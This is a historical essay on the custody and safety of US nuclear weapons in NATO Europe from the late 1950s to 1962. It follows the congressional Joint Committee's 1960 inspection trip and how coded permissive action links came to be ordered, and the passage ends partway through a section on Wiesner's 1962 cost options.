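# Coded locks and safety engineering for nuclear weapons: what scientists pressed for and what followed

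## What did custody and safety of nuclear weapons mean in the late 1950s?

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered the first of these locks in 1962, after several years in which weapons-laboratory scientists, the staff of a congressional committee and White House science advisers had pressed for controls inside the weapons. The laboratories were also trying to keep weapons from exploding by accident in a crash or a fire, and the resulting engineering took much longer to reach the stockpile.

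Both efforts began amid rapid changes in the size, custody and design of the US nuclear arsenal. In 1947 the United States owned 13 nuclear weapons, and a civilian agency held all of them, with the nuclear material stored apart from the rest of the bomb. By the middle of 1959 it owned 12,305, according to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), and the armed services held all but a central reserve. Many newer weapons had their nuclear material permanently inside, and by 1960 some of them were fully assembled on allied aircraft.

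### From the commission to the armed services

Congress put atomic weapons under civilian control with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five full-time civilian commissioners were responsible for developing, making and keeping the weapons, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, nine senators and nine representatives who were required to monitor the program continuously. Two of the commission's laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and, from 1952, Livermore in California, designed the nuclear explosives. A third, Sandia in Albuquerque, engineered the parts around the explosive, chiefly the electrical system that arms and fires the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the military services, drew up the war plans and requested the weapons to carry them out.

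Custody at this stage meant possessing the weapons and looking after them. In May 1948 the committee that linked the Pentagon to the commission listed a custodian's duties, which were to count the weapons, guard them, inspect and repair them, and make them available for training and scientific study. The list did not address who could set one off, but this mattered little while the nuclear parts were kept in a separate vault.

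The military services wanted custody of nuclear weapons. General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the military's special weapons organization, argued in 1948 that troops must handle and repair a weapon before they can rely on it in battle, and that divided control over a force's equipment invites failure. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought the bombs too complicated for the military to look after. President Truman sided with the civilians that July. Legal custody stayed with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, but the military gradually took over much of the work. By 1950, at one storage site, eleven commission employees worked beside about 500 military personnel, who did the guarding and much of the inspection and maintenance.

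During the Korean War, Truman let the armed services station bombs abroad without their nuclear components, and in April 1951 he approved transferring a small number of those components as well. At least one member of the Atomic Energy Commission already considered its custody "an empty concept."

Eisenhower went much further, approving a general plan in December 1954 to disperse weapons to the forces that would use them, overseas and on bases at home. The Joint Chiefs wanted this because commanders expected to use most of their allotted weapons within the first few days of a war and would have no time to fetch them. Eisenhower made an exception for weapons above 600 kilotons, some forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. From August 1955, these stayed in the commission's custody even on military bases. Commission custodians held the nuclear components, and nobody could put one into a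 bomb unless a custodian agreed and was present.

The services found this arrangement a nuisance. Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, told the commission's chairman in April 1956 that it served no real purpose, and that a civilian aboard a warship might give away what the ship carried, however good his cover story. From February 1957 military officers acted as the commission's custodians wherever these weapons were dispersed, so the commission's custody existed largely on paper. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, wrote in 1960 of "fictions" that had grown up between the two agencies about who held what.

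As president of Sandia in the early 1950s, Donald Quarles fought to keep the design of arming and fuzing systems out of the military's hands. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) credits him with saving the laboratory. (S2C is Sandia's shorthand for safety, security and control.) But in 1958, as Deputy Secretary of Defense, he proposed that the military take custody of the big dispersed weapons as well. Eisenhower ordered the transfer on February 26, 1959, leaving only the Joint Chiefs' general reserve, in storage sites, with the Atomic Energy Commission.

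### The sealed pit

Where the nuclear material was kept was also changing in these years. In early weapons it came in a separate capsule, which the crew inserted only when preparing for a strike, usually after takeoff. Without the capsule, a bomb's conventional explosive could burn or blow up and kill people nearby, but there could be no nuclear explosion. Stevens, who spent three decades at this work, calls this protection absolute against everything except deliberate, unauthorized human action, and even someone attempting that would have had to get the capsule from its civilian custodian. In February 1950 the crew of a failing B-36 bomber dropped their weapon into the Pacific and bailed out over British Columbia, and more than 30 accidents and incidents followed between 1951 and 1960. The Sandia engineer Jason Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that these early accidents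 carried no risk of a nuclear detonation because the cores were separate.

Weapons with separate capsules were also slow to prepare for use. In the mid-1950s designers turned to the sealed-pit weapon, whose nuclear material goes inside the explosive at the factory and stays there. According to Stevens, the main attraction was that the design got more out of scarce nuclear material. Weaver adds that sealed-pit weapons were readier for use and less dangerous to the people who handled them.

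The drawback was that safety became a matter of probability. Because the weapons already contained everything needed for a nuclear explosion, protection now depended on switches that kept electrical power from the detonators and on one-point safety, the requirement that an explosion starting at a single point in the conventional explosive produce almost no nuclear yield.

Sealing the pit also changed custody. Earlier bombs could not work as nuclear weapons without a separate capsule, which a guard could keep in a locked room. Sealed-pit weapons had no such capsule, so the Pentagon used an arming plug instead, a removable part that the American custodian kept until the order came. This worked only where there was time to put the plug back.

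### Warheads for allies

In 1956 NATO adopted a strategy that counted on battlefield nuclear weapons from the start of a war, and in December 1957 the alliance's heads of government agreed in Paris to set up stocks of warheads for its common defense. The United States would own and keep custody of the warheads, while host countries would provide storage sites and protect them from outside attack. If war came, the President would release the warheads to NATO's commander, and allied troops would deliver their share with their own aircraft, guns and missiles. The working rule for custody was that nobody without authorization could obtain a weapon, or secret information about it, except by force.

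Allied troops could not prepare for this without equipment and information that American law kept from them. The U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 85-479* (1958), therefore amended the Atomic Energy Act, by then in its 1954 version, and sorted what the President could share into tiers:

- **Allies under an approved agreement** could receive non-nuclear parts of weapons systems, so long as these would not contribute significantly to designing or building a bomb. They could also receive military reactors and fuel, and the secret information needed for defense planning, training, judging an enemy's capabilities, and building aircraft or missiles to fit American warheads.
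- **Allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons** could receive non-nuclear parts of the weapons themselves, nuclear material for weapons, and design information.
- **No ally** could receive a complete weapon under these provisions.

Each agreement had to go before Congress for sixty days, during which the two houses could jointly reject it. Britain signed a broad agreement the day after the law took effect, and within a year Canada, France, West Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Turkey had narrower ones.

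The ban on handing over complete weapons applied only in peacetime, according to a staff officer's reading of the law that General Maxwell Taylor passed on in 1962 in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21*. Once hostilities began, the President could transfer weapons to allies. Before that, he needed a treaty or an agreement approved by a majority of each house of Congress. The officer conceded that the wording of the act did not conclusively establish this peacetime requirement, but the executive branch accepted that Congress had intended it. Taylor cautioned that the study had no official standing.

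It was unclear what counted as handing a weapon over. In January 1960 NATO's Supreme Allied Commander in Europe, an American general who also commanded the US forces there, decided to put allied strike squadrons on quick reaction alert, and the procedures took effect that July. Each squadron kept two aircraft loaded with complete nuclear weapons and ready to go within fifteen minutes. The aircraft and pilots were allied, but an American custodian was supposed to keep the weapon under his control until release.

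The Thor and Jupiter missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union from Europe, raised the same difficulty in another form. An ally owned the missile and the United States owned the warhead, but the two were kept joined in peacetime. Under the "two-key" safeguard, an allied officer and an American officer each held a key, and a launch needed both.

The Pentagon maintained that the United States still had custody because the American holding one of the two keys could always stop the launch. Ramey thought this amounted at most to joint custody, and he recalled that Defense officials had assured Congress in 1958 that nuclear components would stay apart from the aircraft or missile that carried them. Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, took a similar view of weapons loaded on allied aircraft and wanted the law changed to cover them. Representative Chet Holifield, a senior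 member, was willing to accept that the United States kept custody while an allied plane was on the ground but thought custody ended at takeoff unless fighting had already begun. He led a subcommittee to Europe late in 1960 to see the arrangements.

American control was loosest over the nuclear weapons that were closest to use. According to the Department of Defense history, the Pentagon argued that how firmly an American could hold on to a weapon depended on the weapon's characteristics and the time available to prepare it. For slow systems such as the Honest John rocket, the warhead stayed in storage, and even after troops mounted it on the rocket, the American kept the arming plug. Removing a vital part from the Thor and Jupiter missiles was impractical because it would have taken too long to put back. The department had set no minimum standard of custody for quick-reaction forces. Commands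 proposed their own arrangements, and several went ahead without the Secretary of Defense's specific approval.

### Four ideas that "custody" ran together

Laboratory engineers later found it useful to separate several issues that the custody debate had mixed together, such as those raised by a bomb under the wing of an allied fighter on alert.

*Safety* concerns accidents. If the fighter catches fire on the runway, the bomb must not produce a nuclear explosion.

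*Security* concerns theft and seizure. Fences and guards exist so that nobody makes off with the bomb.

*Use control* concerns someone who has a nuclear weapon but no authority to use it. Stevens defines it narrowly as the chance that an adversary could produce a nuclear detonation after physical security has failed, and he dates serious concern about it to the late 1950s, when weapons were deployed in allied countries. The term now usually refers more broadly to all the features and procedures that permit authorized use and prevent or delay unauthorized use.

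*Reliability* is the chance that the bomb works as intended when someone with authority orders its use.

A weapon can do well on three of these and badly on the fourth. If the pilot takes off without orders, the bomb has had no accident, has not been stolen, and will very probably work. Only use control could stop him from using it, and in 1960 use control on that runway depended on the American custodian. A sentry at the fence does not protect the bomb from fire, and a bomb that can survive a fire harmlessly is no harder for the pilot to drop.

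Reliability was the earliest concern. When the country had only a handful of bombs, each one had to work, and designers at Los Alamos aimed for no more than one failure in 50,000 uses. They achieved this partly by duplicating components so that a bomb would still work if one part failed. As nuclear material became more plentiful in the early 1950s, a joint committee of military and civilian experts relaxed the goal to one failure in 100.

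The other aims conflict with this one, a tension people in the field call always/never: a weapon must always work when ordered and never explode otherwise. Weaver explains that any part added to block an accidental or unauthorized detonation can also stick and make the weapon a dud in war. A hypothetical blocking switch that jammed once in a thousand uses would take up about a tenth of the failure allowance under the relaxed goal, but its failure rate would be fifty times the whole allowance under the original goal.

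The military had a real argument against extra parts, though its strength depended on how often the new part would fail and how many duds a war plan could allow for. In the late 1950s Sandia's engineers pressed for a device on ballistic missile warheads that would close the arming circuit only after sensing flight conditions such as acceleration. The Army objected that one more switch would hurt reliability.

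## How was weak custody in Europe discovered?

The Joint Committee's doubts about custody in Europe came to a head over the Genie, an American air-to-air rocket with a nuclear warhead. In 1959 the Eisenhower administration wanted to put it on the Royal Air Force's Lightning fighters, which were meant to intercept Soviet bombers, though British pilots never received it. The rocket's nuclear parts could not be separated from the rest, so the British planes would have carried the complete weapon.

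### American rockets on British fighters

American control would have depended on a series of permissions. British commanders would declare maximum readiness, and the American commander in Europe, or someone above him, would confirm it. The fighters could then take off with their rockets. Before a pilot fired, the air defenders had to identify the target as hostile under agreed rules, and the American commander or one of his chief subordinates had to confirm the identification. If the pilot returned without firing, "custody" of the rocket would revert to the United States, which implied that the United States did not have custody during the flight.

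The Atomic Energy Act forbade any person to transfer or possess an atomic weapon, and its definition of "person" included foreign governments. The Pentagon's general counsel argued that the plan involved no transfer, and that if it did, the transfer would happen only in the face of hostilities, when the President's constitutional powers covered it. In January 1960 the committee had a legal memorandum, now filed with Ramey's paper, that disputed both points. It argued that moving a weapon from an American storage bunker to a British aircraft looked very much like a transfer. Officials had repeatedly told Congress in 1958 that the United States would "hold" the weapons, and Representative Craig Hosmer had assured the House that allies would get no finished weapons at all. On the President's powers, the memorandum cited the Supreme Court's ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills,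 in which Justice Jackson wrote that presidential power is weakest when it runs against the will of Congress. The memorandum conceded that the legal question was not clear-cut either way.

They also listed alternatives. Britain could build its own Genies from American parts and information, as the 1958 law allowed. Congress could pass a resolution or change the law, or the United States could station its own fighters in Britain. The drafters could not establish how an American would keep custody of the rocket while it hung on a British plane on the ground. The Pentagon had told the committee that the two air forces would work out the procedures later.

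The committee discussed these issues in a closed hearing on February 2, 1960. Its members doubted that the President could release a weapon before an actual attack, which they defined as a shot fired or a bomb dropped on allied forces or territory. This definition was a problem for air defense, because interceptors are meant to reach bombers before they drop anything. The State Department's witness stressed that Britain was responsible for defending all of its airspace, including over American bases. According to a later State Department account, he blurred the difference between actual hostilities and readiness for a surprise attack as much as he could. The members were not persuaded, and the administration did not pursue the matter further.

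A New York newspaper ran a well-informed story about the secret hearing the next morning, a reporter asked Eisenhower about sharing weapons with allies, and Senator Anderson felt obliged to issue a statement recalling what officials had promised in 1958. On February 9 Holifield complained on the House floor of a campaign to win acceptance for the fiction that "after all a nuclear weapon is just another weapon." The Genie plan, on hold since late 1959 at the committee's request, lapsed for lack of money that summer. According to the Department of Defense history, the committee took little notice. Its members had begun asking about American weapons already on allied planes and missiles.

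### What the Pentagon did not report

Since 1954 the law had required the Defense Department to keep the committee fully and currently informed about its atomic work, including matters still undecided. Ramey wrote in his 1960 paper that the Pentagon's procedures called for reporting only "significant" matters, and only after the department had taken final action. The committee officially learned of the two-key arrangement for the Thor and Jupiter missiles because it asked.

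Ramey also thought that officials were using secrecy to steer public debate. While the two-key system was still officially secret, they let newspaper correspondents tour a Thor base in England, and photographs of the system appeared in print. By August 1960 *Time* had published a picture of an American major with his key at the launch panel. Committee members who followed the secrecy rules still could not discuss the system in public. Ramey accepted that there might be good technical and military reasons for joining warheads to missiles in peacetime. He objected that Congress had passed the 1958 law on one understanding of the practice and nobody had told it when the practice changed.

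In the spring of 1960 the United States assured the Soviet government in writing that custody of the warheads in the NATO stockpile remained exclusively American. On May 16 the committee wrote to the Secretary of State, agreeing that American law required exclusive American custody but saying it was difficult to see how a warhead fixed to a missile under another nation's operational control could meet that requirement.

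A month later Ramey sent Anderson and Holifield a draft amendment that would have required Americans to keep "sole and exclusive possession" of weapons abroad in peacetime, with two exceptions. The President could agree to joint possession with Britain, or with a multinational NATO force, but not with any single country on the continent. He could also hand weapons over once war had begun, or after publicly declaring that hostilities were imminent and a national emergency existed. Ramey insisted on a multinational force because of the risk of a coup. If soldiers from many countries guarded a missile base alongside the Americans, "trigger happy" officers in the host country would find it harder to take over the base and start a war.

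Ramey was therefore already worried about unauthorized use in June 1960. He proposed changing who guarded the weapon but no changes to the weapon itself. The administration opposed any amendment. In December the State Department told the committee that a law on joint possession would limit American freedom of action.

### The inspection trip

The committee had meanwhile told its staff to study civilian control over military atomic work, and a trip to Europe became part of that study. According to an outline dated November 15, 1960, the staff expected to examine how to prevent accidental or unauthorized use while still guaranteeing a quick response. They also expected to examine the allies' growing doubts that the United States would release the weapons in a crisis, and the "legal fictions" that had grown up around custody.

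The five members who went were Holifield, Senator Bennett, and Representatives Aspinall, Hosmer and Westland. In a letter signed by Holifield, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) later told Kennedy that the group had visited more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. John Graham, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission who soon became its acting chairman, went with them. Senior staff and consultants from Los Alamos and Livermore helped prepare the subcommittee's report and reviewed it word for word.

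One of the Los Alamos people was Harold Agnew, a physicist who had filmed the Hiroshima explosion from an accompanying plane and who later directed the laboratory. Richard Garwin (2015), in his memoir *Harold M. Agnew*, writes that the visitors, Agnew above all, were appalled. On one bomb they found that somebody had pulled out a safety wire and pushed it only partway back. The wire was meant to keep the bomb from arming while it was under the wing. With the wire in that position, Garwin writes, a hard landing was much more likely to end in a nuclear explosion. An American crew could have made the same mistake, which had nothing to do with allied pilots or rogue intentions.

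### The sentry on the runway

In Garwin's version of the best-known story from the trip, quick-reaction planes with German pilots stood loaded with American weapons at bases in Germany, and the only thing to stop a pilot from taking off on his own initiative was one American soldier at the end of the runway with an automatic rifle and orders to shoot.

In a recollection that Gizmodo quotes, Agnew says he asked a young soldier what he would do if the pilots came "running out and they're gonna take off" and nobody had told him that it was all right. The soldier was unsure, so Agnew advised him to fire at the bombs, saying "shoot at those things and don't worry about it." In another published version, the soldier is eighteen, carries a carbine and is stationed in Germany or possibly Turkey. He answers that he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb instead.

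The versions differ on the gun, the country and whether the soldier had an answer, and they probably all go back to Agnew. Garwin cites no source for the passage, but he may well have heard it from Agnew, whom he had known since they were graduate students in Chicago. Garwin had also worked on the locks in Kennedy's White House. In *Interview with Harold M. Agnew*, Palevsky (2005) recorded Agnew, at 84, still discussing how the locks came about. Holifield's letter to Kennedy, written within about three months of the trip, does not mention a sentry. The dialogue is best treated as one man's memory, improved by retelling.

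The situation it describes has much better support. The quick-reaction order of January 1960 put complete weapons on allied aircraft, and the subcommittee's report, as quoted in the Department of Defense history, refers to American custodians' "limited possession" of weapons on alert aircraft and missiles. Agnew's advice to fire a rifle at the bomb, which was full of conventional explosive, also makes sense only if the soldier had no better way to keep custody of it.

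### What the members reported

Holifield sent Kennedy the summary portion of the report on February 15, 1961, with the unanimous endorsement of the five members. In the covering letter the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy drew his attention to the possible consequences of an accidental or unauthorized detonation, and blamed part of the danger on the "fictional weapons custody system now in use." Many of the findings were practical:

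- **Jupiter missiles.** Holifield had visited a base in Italy and thought it highly vulnerable. The members wanted new precautions against sabotage and some way of shielding the missiles, and protection from rifle fire was among their recommendations. They opposed building five more Jupiter sites in Turkey, which would have held fifteen missiles, because the sites would be exposed and the country was politically unstable. They suggested Polaris missiles, which submarines could carry, as a substitute.
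- **Guards.** At least two Americans should accompany every weapon in transit, whatever protection the host government provided. In January Holifield had already complained of too few custodians in Italy.
- **Communications.** The United States and NATO should have two complete and separate networks, in case political indecision in an emergency led to confused signals.
- **Emergencies.** American units should have their own vehicles for removing warheads and their own means of destroying them. The members also thought accidents increasingly likely and wanted more people trained to deal with them.
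- **Unauthorized use.** The weapons should have new means of arming and disarming.

Nearly all of these called for more people, more equipment or a change of plan, and only the last meant altering the weapon. The Department of Defense history, written seventeen years later, describes it as a recommendation to install permissive action links on every weapon in NATO Europe. That name probably came later, since Garwin recalls that the device was at first called a "preventive" action link. In early 1961 the members were asking for a kind of device that engineers had yet to develop.

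The members' harshest criticism was that the State and Defense Departments had failed to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act, both in their arrangements with allies and in what they had kept from Congress. Their main example was the January 1960 alert order, which nobody had brought to the committee before it took effect. They also found that the agreements Congress had insisted on reviewing in 1958 governed very little. Of the weapons systems they saw, only fighter-bombers were thought to need such an agreement before an allied unit became operational, and then only for the last two weeks of training. The allied crews they met had received little or none of the secret atomic information that the 1958 law was meant to let them have, and the members wondered whether those provisions had been necessary.

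They did not tell Kennedy which form of custody to choose. They set out six possibilities:

1. The United States keeps complete possession and custody.
2. The United States goes back to holding the warhead, or its nuclear component, apart from the aircraft or missile, as Congress had expected in 1958.
3. The current "fictional" custody continues, with some elements of joint possession between the United States and the host country.
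4. The United States and NATO openly share possession of weapons on alert, through multinational task forces.
5. The United States transfers the weapons, or control over them, to an independent NATO force.
6. The United States transfers weapons to individual NATO countries, on terms that differ from one to the next.

The November 15 outline contained only the last five options, so the first was added during or after the trip. The fourth resembled Ramey's June proposal. Each option had an obvious drawback. Holding the warheads separately would satisfy the law but slow the response to an attack. The last two would give up American control altogether. A lock inside the weapon was not on the list because it did not settle who possessed the weapon, but it could make the third option far less dangerous by preventing an allied pilot on the runway from using the bomb under his wing.

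### The State Department's objection

State Department staff who summarized the report for their superiors were unimpressed. They thought many of the committee's members had gone to Europe hoping to confirm their belief that American custody was loose, and had found examples that did so. In their view, the committee now saw itself as the leading champion of civilian control and was taking up political and economic questions that belonged to the foreign affairs committees. It also seemed to them to assume that only Britain was a reliable partner. They found the committee's position hard to define, since its members feared both that nuclear weapons would spread to more countries and that allies might stop the United States from using its own.

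The legal conclusion came before the trip. Ramey had already been writing about "fictions" for months, and the phrase "fictional custody" was in the November outline. The report also questioned the whole place of nuclear weapons in NATO's defenses and called for a re-evaluation of the alliance, although Holifield assured Kennedy that nobody wanted to abandon it.

The staff's complaint, however, was about motives and jurisdiction, and they did not show that the members had misdescribed the bases. The State Department may not have been able to. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a department official named Farley had asked General Lauris Norstad, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander, to let State officials visit the storage sites so that they would know enough about custody to defend it against critics in Congress. Until then the department had trusted the Pentagon to prevent unauthorized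 access.

### Why the White House listened

Other people worried about nuclear weapons in Europe, but very few could visit the bases and ask questions. The committee's members and staff could see secret material, and the law entitled them to be told about military atomic work. Because their findings were secret, nobody outside the government could check them. But the secrecy also let the committee give a new President awkward details without him or the Pentagon having to answer for them in the newspapers.

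The committee could also withhold its support for a planned agreement on atomic cooperation with Italy. On January 6, 1961, Holifield asked Eisenhower's administration not to submit it until the committee had reassessed NATO, citing the cost and vulnerability of the Jupiter bases, possible coups and the shortage of custodians. Eisenhower sent it anyway on January 17, three days before he left office, making Kennedy's administration responsible for it while Congress could still reject it. State Department staff warned that whoever testified for the agreement would face questions about the entire NATO arrangement.

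The consultants from Los Alamos and Livermore made the criticism harder to dismiss as a quarrel over jurisdiction, because they knew how the weapons worked and could judge whether a proposed change was feasible. Graham's presence also mattered. He was acting chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission on February 7, when it told Kennedy that it was holding back on Eisenhower's final order to disperse more weapons so that the new President could review it. According to the Department of Defense history, the commission did so partly because it was concerned about sending still more weapons to Western Europe.

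Kennedy had already ordered a review of defense policy and had asked Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, to lead a study of NATO. Holifield sent the report before the committee was formally organized so that it would arrive in time for both. The Pentagon's historians thought the timing could hardly have been better. They wrote that the Defense Department had won its fight for custody and was about to lose control of the weapons, and that the committee's report "just might have provided the decisive blow." The word "might" is fair, because Kennedy's advisers were already uneasy about nuclear weapons in Europe and the report gave them specific cases.

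Holifield then arranged for Agnew, a weapons designer with a technical remedy, to meet Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped further dispersals to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. The presidential order followed in 1962.

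## How did the coded lock become a presidential order?

Kennedy signed the order for coded locks on June 6, 1962, almost sixteen months after Holifield sent him the committee's report. When the committee toured Europe, Sandia already had a switch that could serve as a lock. Much of the argument between the report and the order was about which weapons should have one.

### Who thought of it first

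Of the people with a claim to the idea, Fred Iklé was the first to write it down. He was a sociologist at RAND, a research organization that worked for the Air Force. In October 1958 he wrote a memorandum on how a nuclear weapon might go off by accident or without authorization. He proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and using more environmental sensors, such as the flight-sensing device that Sandia wanted on missile warheads. Wellerstein (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, counts the memorandum among the key documents in the history of nuclear safety.

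Iklé restated his reasoning decades later in a passage that Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reproduces. He argued that deterrence can hold off a deliberate attack but cannot prevent an accident or dissuade a madman, and that in the 1950s a single airman might have had access to a weapon and set it off alone. He therefore wanted two people in charge of every critical control and coded locks on weapons and missiles.

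RAND sent Iklé to brief the Pentagon, and he credits General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force with carrying out all his recommendations. This cannot be right about the locks, because in May 1962 Wiesner was still describing the available hardware as "development quality." Even the two-person rule was incomplete, since Sandia's safety engineers were still recommending it, along with coded controls, in an October 1961 laboratory report described by the National Security Archive (2022). LeMay may well have tightened procedures at bomber bases, but Iklé would still have only a weak claim to getting the locks adopted, though a good one to proposing them.

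Sandia National Laboratories claims credit for the hardware, dating the lock to 1960 and giving its purpose as preventing unauthorized use. Stevens, however, writes that the switch came out of work on accidents. Environmental sensors suited missiles, which accelerate in a way that a truck or a dropped crate does not. They did not work for atomic demolition charges, which soldiers carry to a spot and leave there, because nothing in that journey is distinctive enough for a sensor to recognize. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, got around the problem by inventing an electromechanical switch that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The pulses replaced the signal that a missile's flight would have provided. They amounted to a code, though Wilkes had not designed it to defeat a codebreaker.

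In 1960 two of his colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, described this kind of work to Agnew in a routine briefing. When Agnew came back from the committee's tour that December, he connected the switch with what he had seen on the runways. Agnew, Cotter and John Foster, a physicist at Livermore, then suggested hardware for controlling the use of weapons. Stevens credits Foster with nothing else, so Foster's share in the original idea is hard to judge. Stevens took no part in these events and pieced them together from documents and from people who did. He also worked at Sandia, and he describes with some pride the laboratory's habit of building working devices long before any customer had asked for them.

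He does not mention Iklé in his account of the switch, and Wilkes may never have read Iklé. Agnew has a narrower claim to credit than Iklé or Wilkes, since he neither proposed the first lock nor built it. But he knew about both the switch and the runways, and Holifield could get him a hearing in the White House. He was probably not the only person to bring the idea there, because a Pentagon official had been working toward it separately.

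### The briefing for Acheson

On February 21, 1961, six days after Holifield sent his report, Wiesner and the Pentagon official, Marvin Stern, briefed Dean Acheson for his study of NATO. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, and Henry Owen of the State Department also took part. The State Department's notes of the meeting, *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, are unusually frank.

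Stern had spent six months studying the strategic forces in the United States. He said that a few enemy weapons could destroy the top commanders in Washington, Omaha and Norfolk, and the order to retaliate might never go out. The military was not troubled by this because it expected loyal aircraft commanders to recognize that a war was on and attack. Stern thought that such an attack would be haphazard and miss many of its targets. He also thought that an officer prepared to attack without orders might mistake an accident for a war. Lincoln Air Force Base was 40 miles from the bomber headquarters at Omaha, and a commander on alert at Lincoln could see the mushroom cloud from an accidental explosion at Omaha and conclude that a war had begun.

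He had examples to show that accidents were a serious danger. In one, a Nike-Hercules air defense missile was launched by accident from a battery that had nuclear warheads on half its missiles. That missile happened to carry a conventional warhead.

Stern then described a remedy already in use at home. Declassifiers have removed the key words, but he evidently said that airborne bombers now received something along with the order to attack, and that the weapon would not function without it. The note-taker presumed that this applied only to newer types. It may be part of what Iklé remembered LeMay doing. Stern called the device an "interlock-permissive link" and said that the same principle could work in NATO. (Stevens writes that the lock was at first a "Prescribed Action Link" and that the armed services insisted on "Permissive" during the studies of 1961. Stern was using the second word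 before most of those studies began.)

Wiesner then described two fighter-bombers on alert in Europe, in a country whose name is still secret, that could take off within five minutes. They stood inside a fence, armed with nuclear weapons. Four guards stood outside the fence, an American officer sat beside a telephone in the pilots' ready room, and one American serviceman inside the fence had custody of both weapons. The pilots could take off if they chose to. Wiesner may have got this from the committee's report or from Agnew, so his account does not independently confirm the story of the sentry. It does show that a version without the dialogue was circulating within about ten weeks of the trip.

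He concluded that the American military had been operating illegally and that Holifield, whom officials tended to treat as an obstructor, was partly right. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy also wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law."

The group also discussed a lock that needed more than one code. Wohlstetter suggested giving host countries a code of their own, which would have let them veto a strike. The Italian government, for one, wanted a say in the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory. Owen asked about the idea after Acheson had left, and learned that it would be perfectly feasible to require signals from NATO's commander, the United States and the host country together. The plans that Wiesner put to Kennedy the following year did not include a host-country code.

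### A year of studies

Stern put his case to Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, on March 22. That July, a State Department lawyer reviewed the paper in the department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) and found it candid and constructive in intent. According to Rizzuto's (2018) summary of the review, an electronic interlock was attractive because it might let someone far away, possibly the President himself, release a weapon, but the technology was "unfortunately" some years off. The lawyer was much more critical of a paper by the Joint Chiefs, which gave the impression that commanders under attack would fire almost automatically, without waiting for the President.

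Three committees studied the locks between the spring of 1961 and the following winter. Stern led the first, retired General Earl Partridge led the second, and the Pentagon's atomic support agency ran the third. Stevens reports that some of these committees opposed any hardware because they thought guarding the weapons was enough.

On August 31, less than three weeks after East Germany began to wall off West Berlin, President Kennedy asked Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, to have Partridge's task force look urgently at control of nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. He asked about the weapons' custody and location, and about command and communications. McNamara forwarded a preliminary report on October 7, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk summarized it for Kennedy in *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*.

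Partridge considered the safeguards on weapons for American units adequate against accidental detonation and hostile seizure. For weapons meant for allied units, he recommended tighter custodial procedures. American commanders in the field already had orders not to fire or make final preparations for firing without specific authority from the US commander in Europe. Partridge thought a lock would make those orders more effective, and he urged the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission to give its development and production priority.

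Partridge wrote only one sentence about where the weapons were, approving General Norstad's deployments based on "limited inspections." Rusk told Kennedy that the first draft had not included even that sentence. The task force added it after somebody pointed out that Kennedy had asked about this, and some members admitted that they had not focused on the question during their trip to Europe.

Partridge also feared that headquarters and communications in NATO Europe were so vulnerable that an enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorize their use. Any coded lock would face this problem, because the code would have to travel over the same communications.

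Rusk enclosed a draft reply for Kennedy to send to McNamara. In it, Kennedy would say he hoped the locks would be ready in time to matter in the Berlin crisis. He would also ask about the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that infantry fired from a recoilless gun and that was effective only in the hands of front-line troops. Norstad had spoken of keeping nuclear weapons away from such troops, and Kennedy would ask whether that would affect plans to give the weapon to allied forces, at least before the lock was available. Kennedy's halt to further dispersals had evidently not settled every case. But the draft, like the halt, implied that allies might have to wait for the locks before they got more weapons, which gave anyone who wanted wider deployment a reason to want the locks finished.

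Rusk described the lock as a device that McNamara had already directed his department to develop. General Taylor, then Kennedy's military adviser, found little sign of direction when he visited the laboratories early in 1962. He reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (1962) that the scientists were working on their own initiative and had set their own objectives. Sandia's simple combination lock, intended chiefly for the Jupiter missiles, would be ready that fall. It would guard against deliberate misuse but would delay by only a few hours an intruder who knew how to take the warhead apart. Livermore was designing a more sophisticated lock that would also resist tampering, but it would take several years and could go only into new weapons.

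Taylor thought the scientists needed to know how well the device had to perform, how long they had to produce it, which weapons it was for, and who in the chain of command would hold the code. Wiesner could estimate costs for the first three.

### Five ways to draw the line

At Kennedy's request, Wiesner worked out with the commission and the Pentagon what a crash program would involve. His reply of May 29, 1962, forms part of the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He began with what he considered policy decisions: whether to put locks on every dispersed weapon or only on the most worrying ones, with quick reaction, high yield and long range; whether to include American forces' weapons or only those for allies; and whether to include weapons based in Britain or only those on the Continent. He listed four purposes a lock might serve, from stopping one deranged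 soldier to making a stolen weapon useless, but did not try to design a program around any of them. Instead, he asked what the best available equipment could do and how soon the laboratories could supply it.

The type of lock would depend on the weapon. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset numerical code. Bombs that could not easily be fitted with one, and short-range weapons such as the Honest John, would get a mechanical combination lock until something better was available. Wiesner had nothing specific to propose for the Davy Crockett, because it was so small and might be deployed so far forward.

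The commission estimated what five programs would cost, each covering more weapons than the one before.

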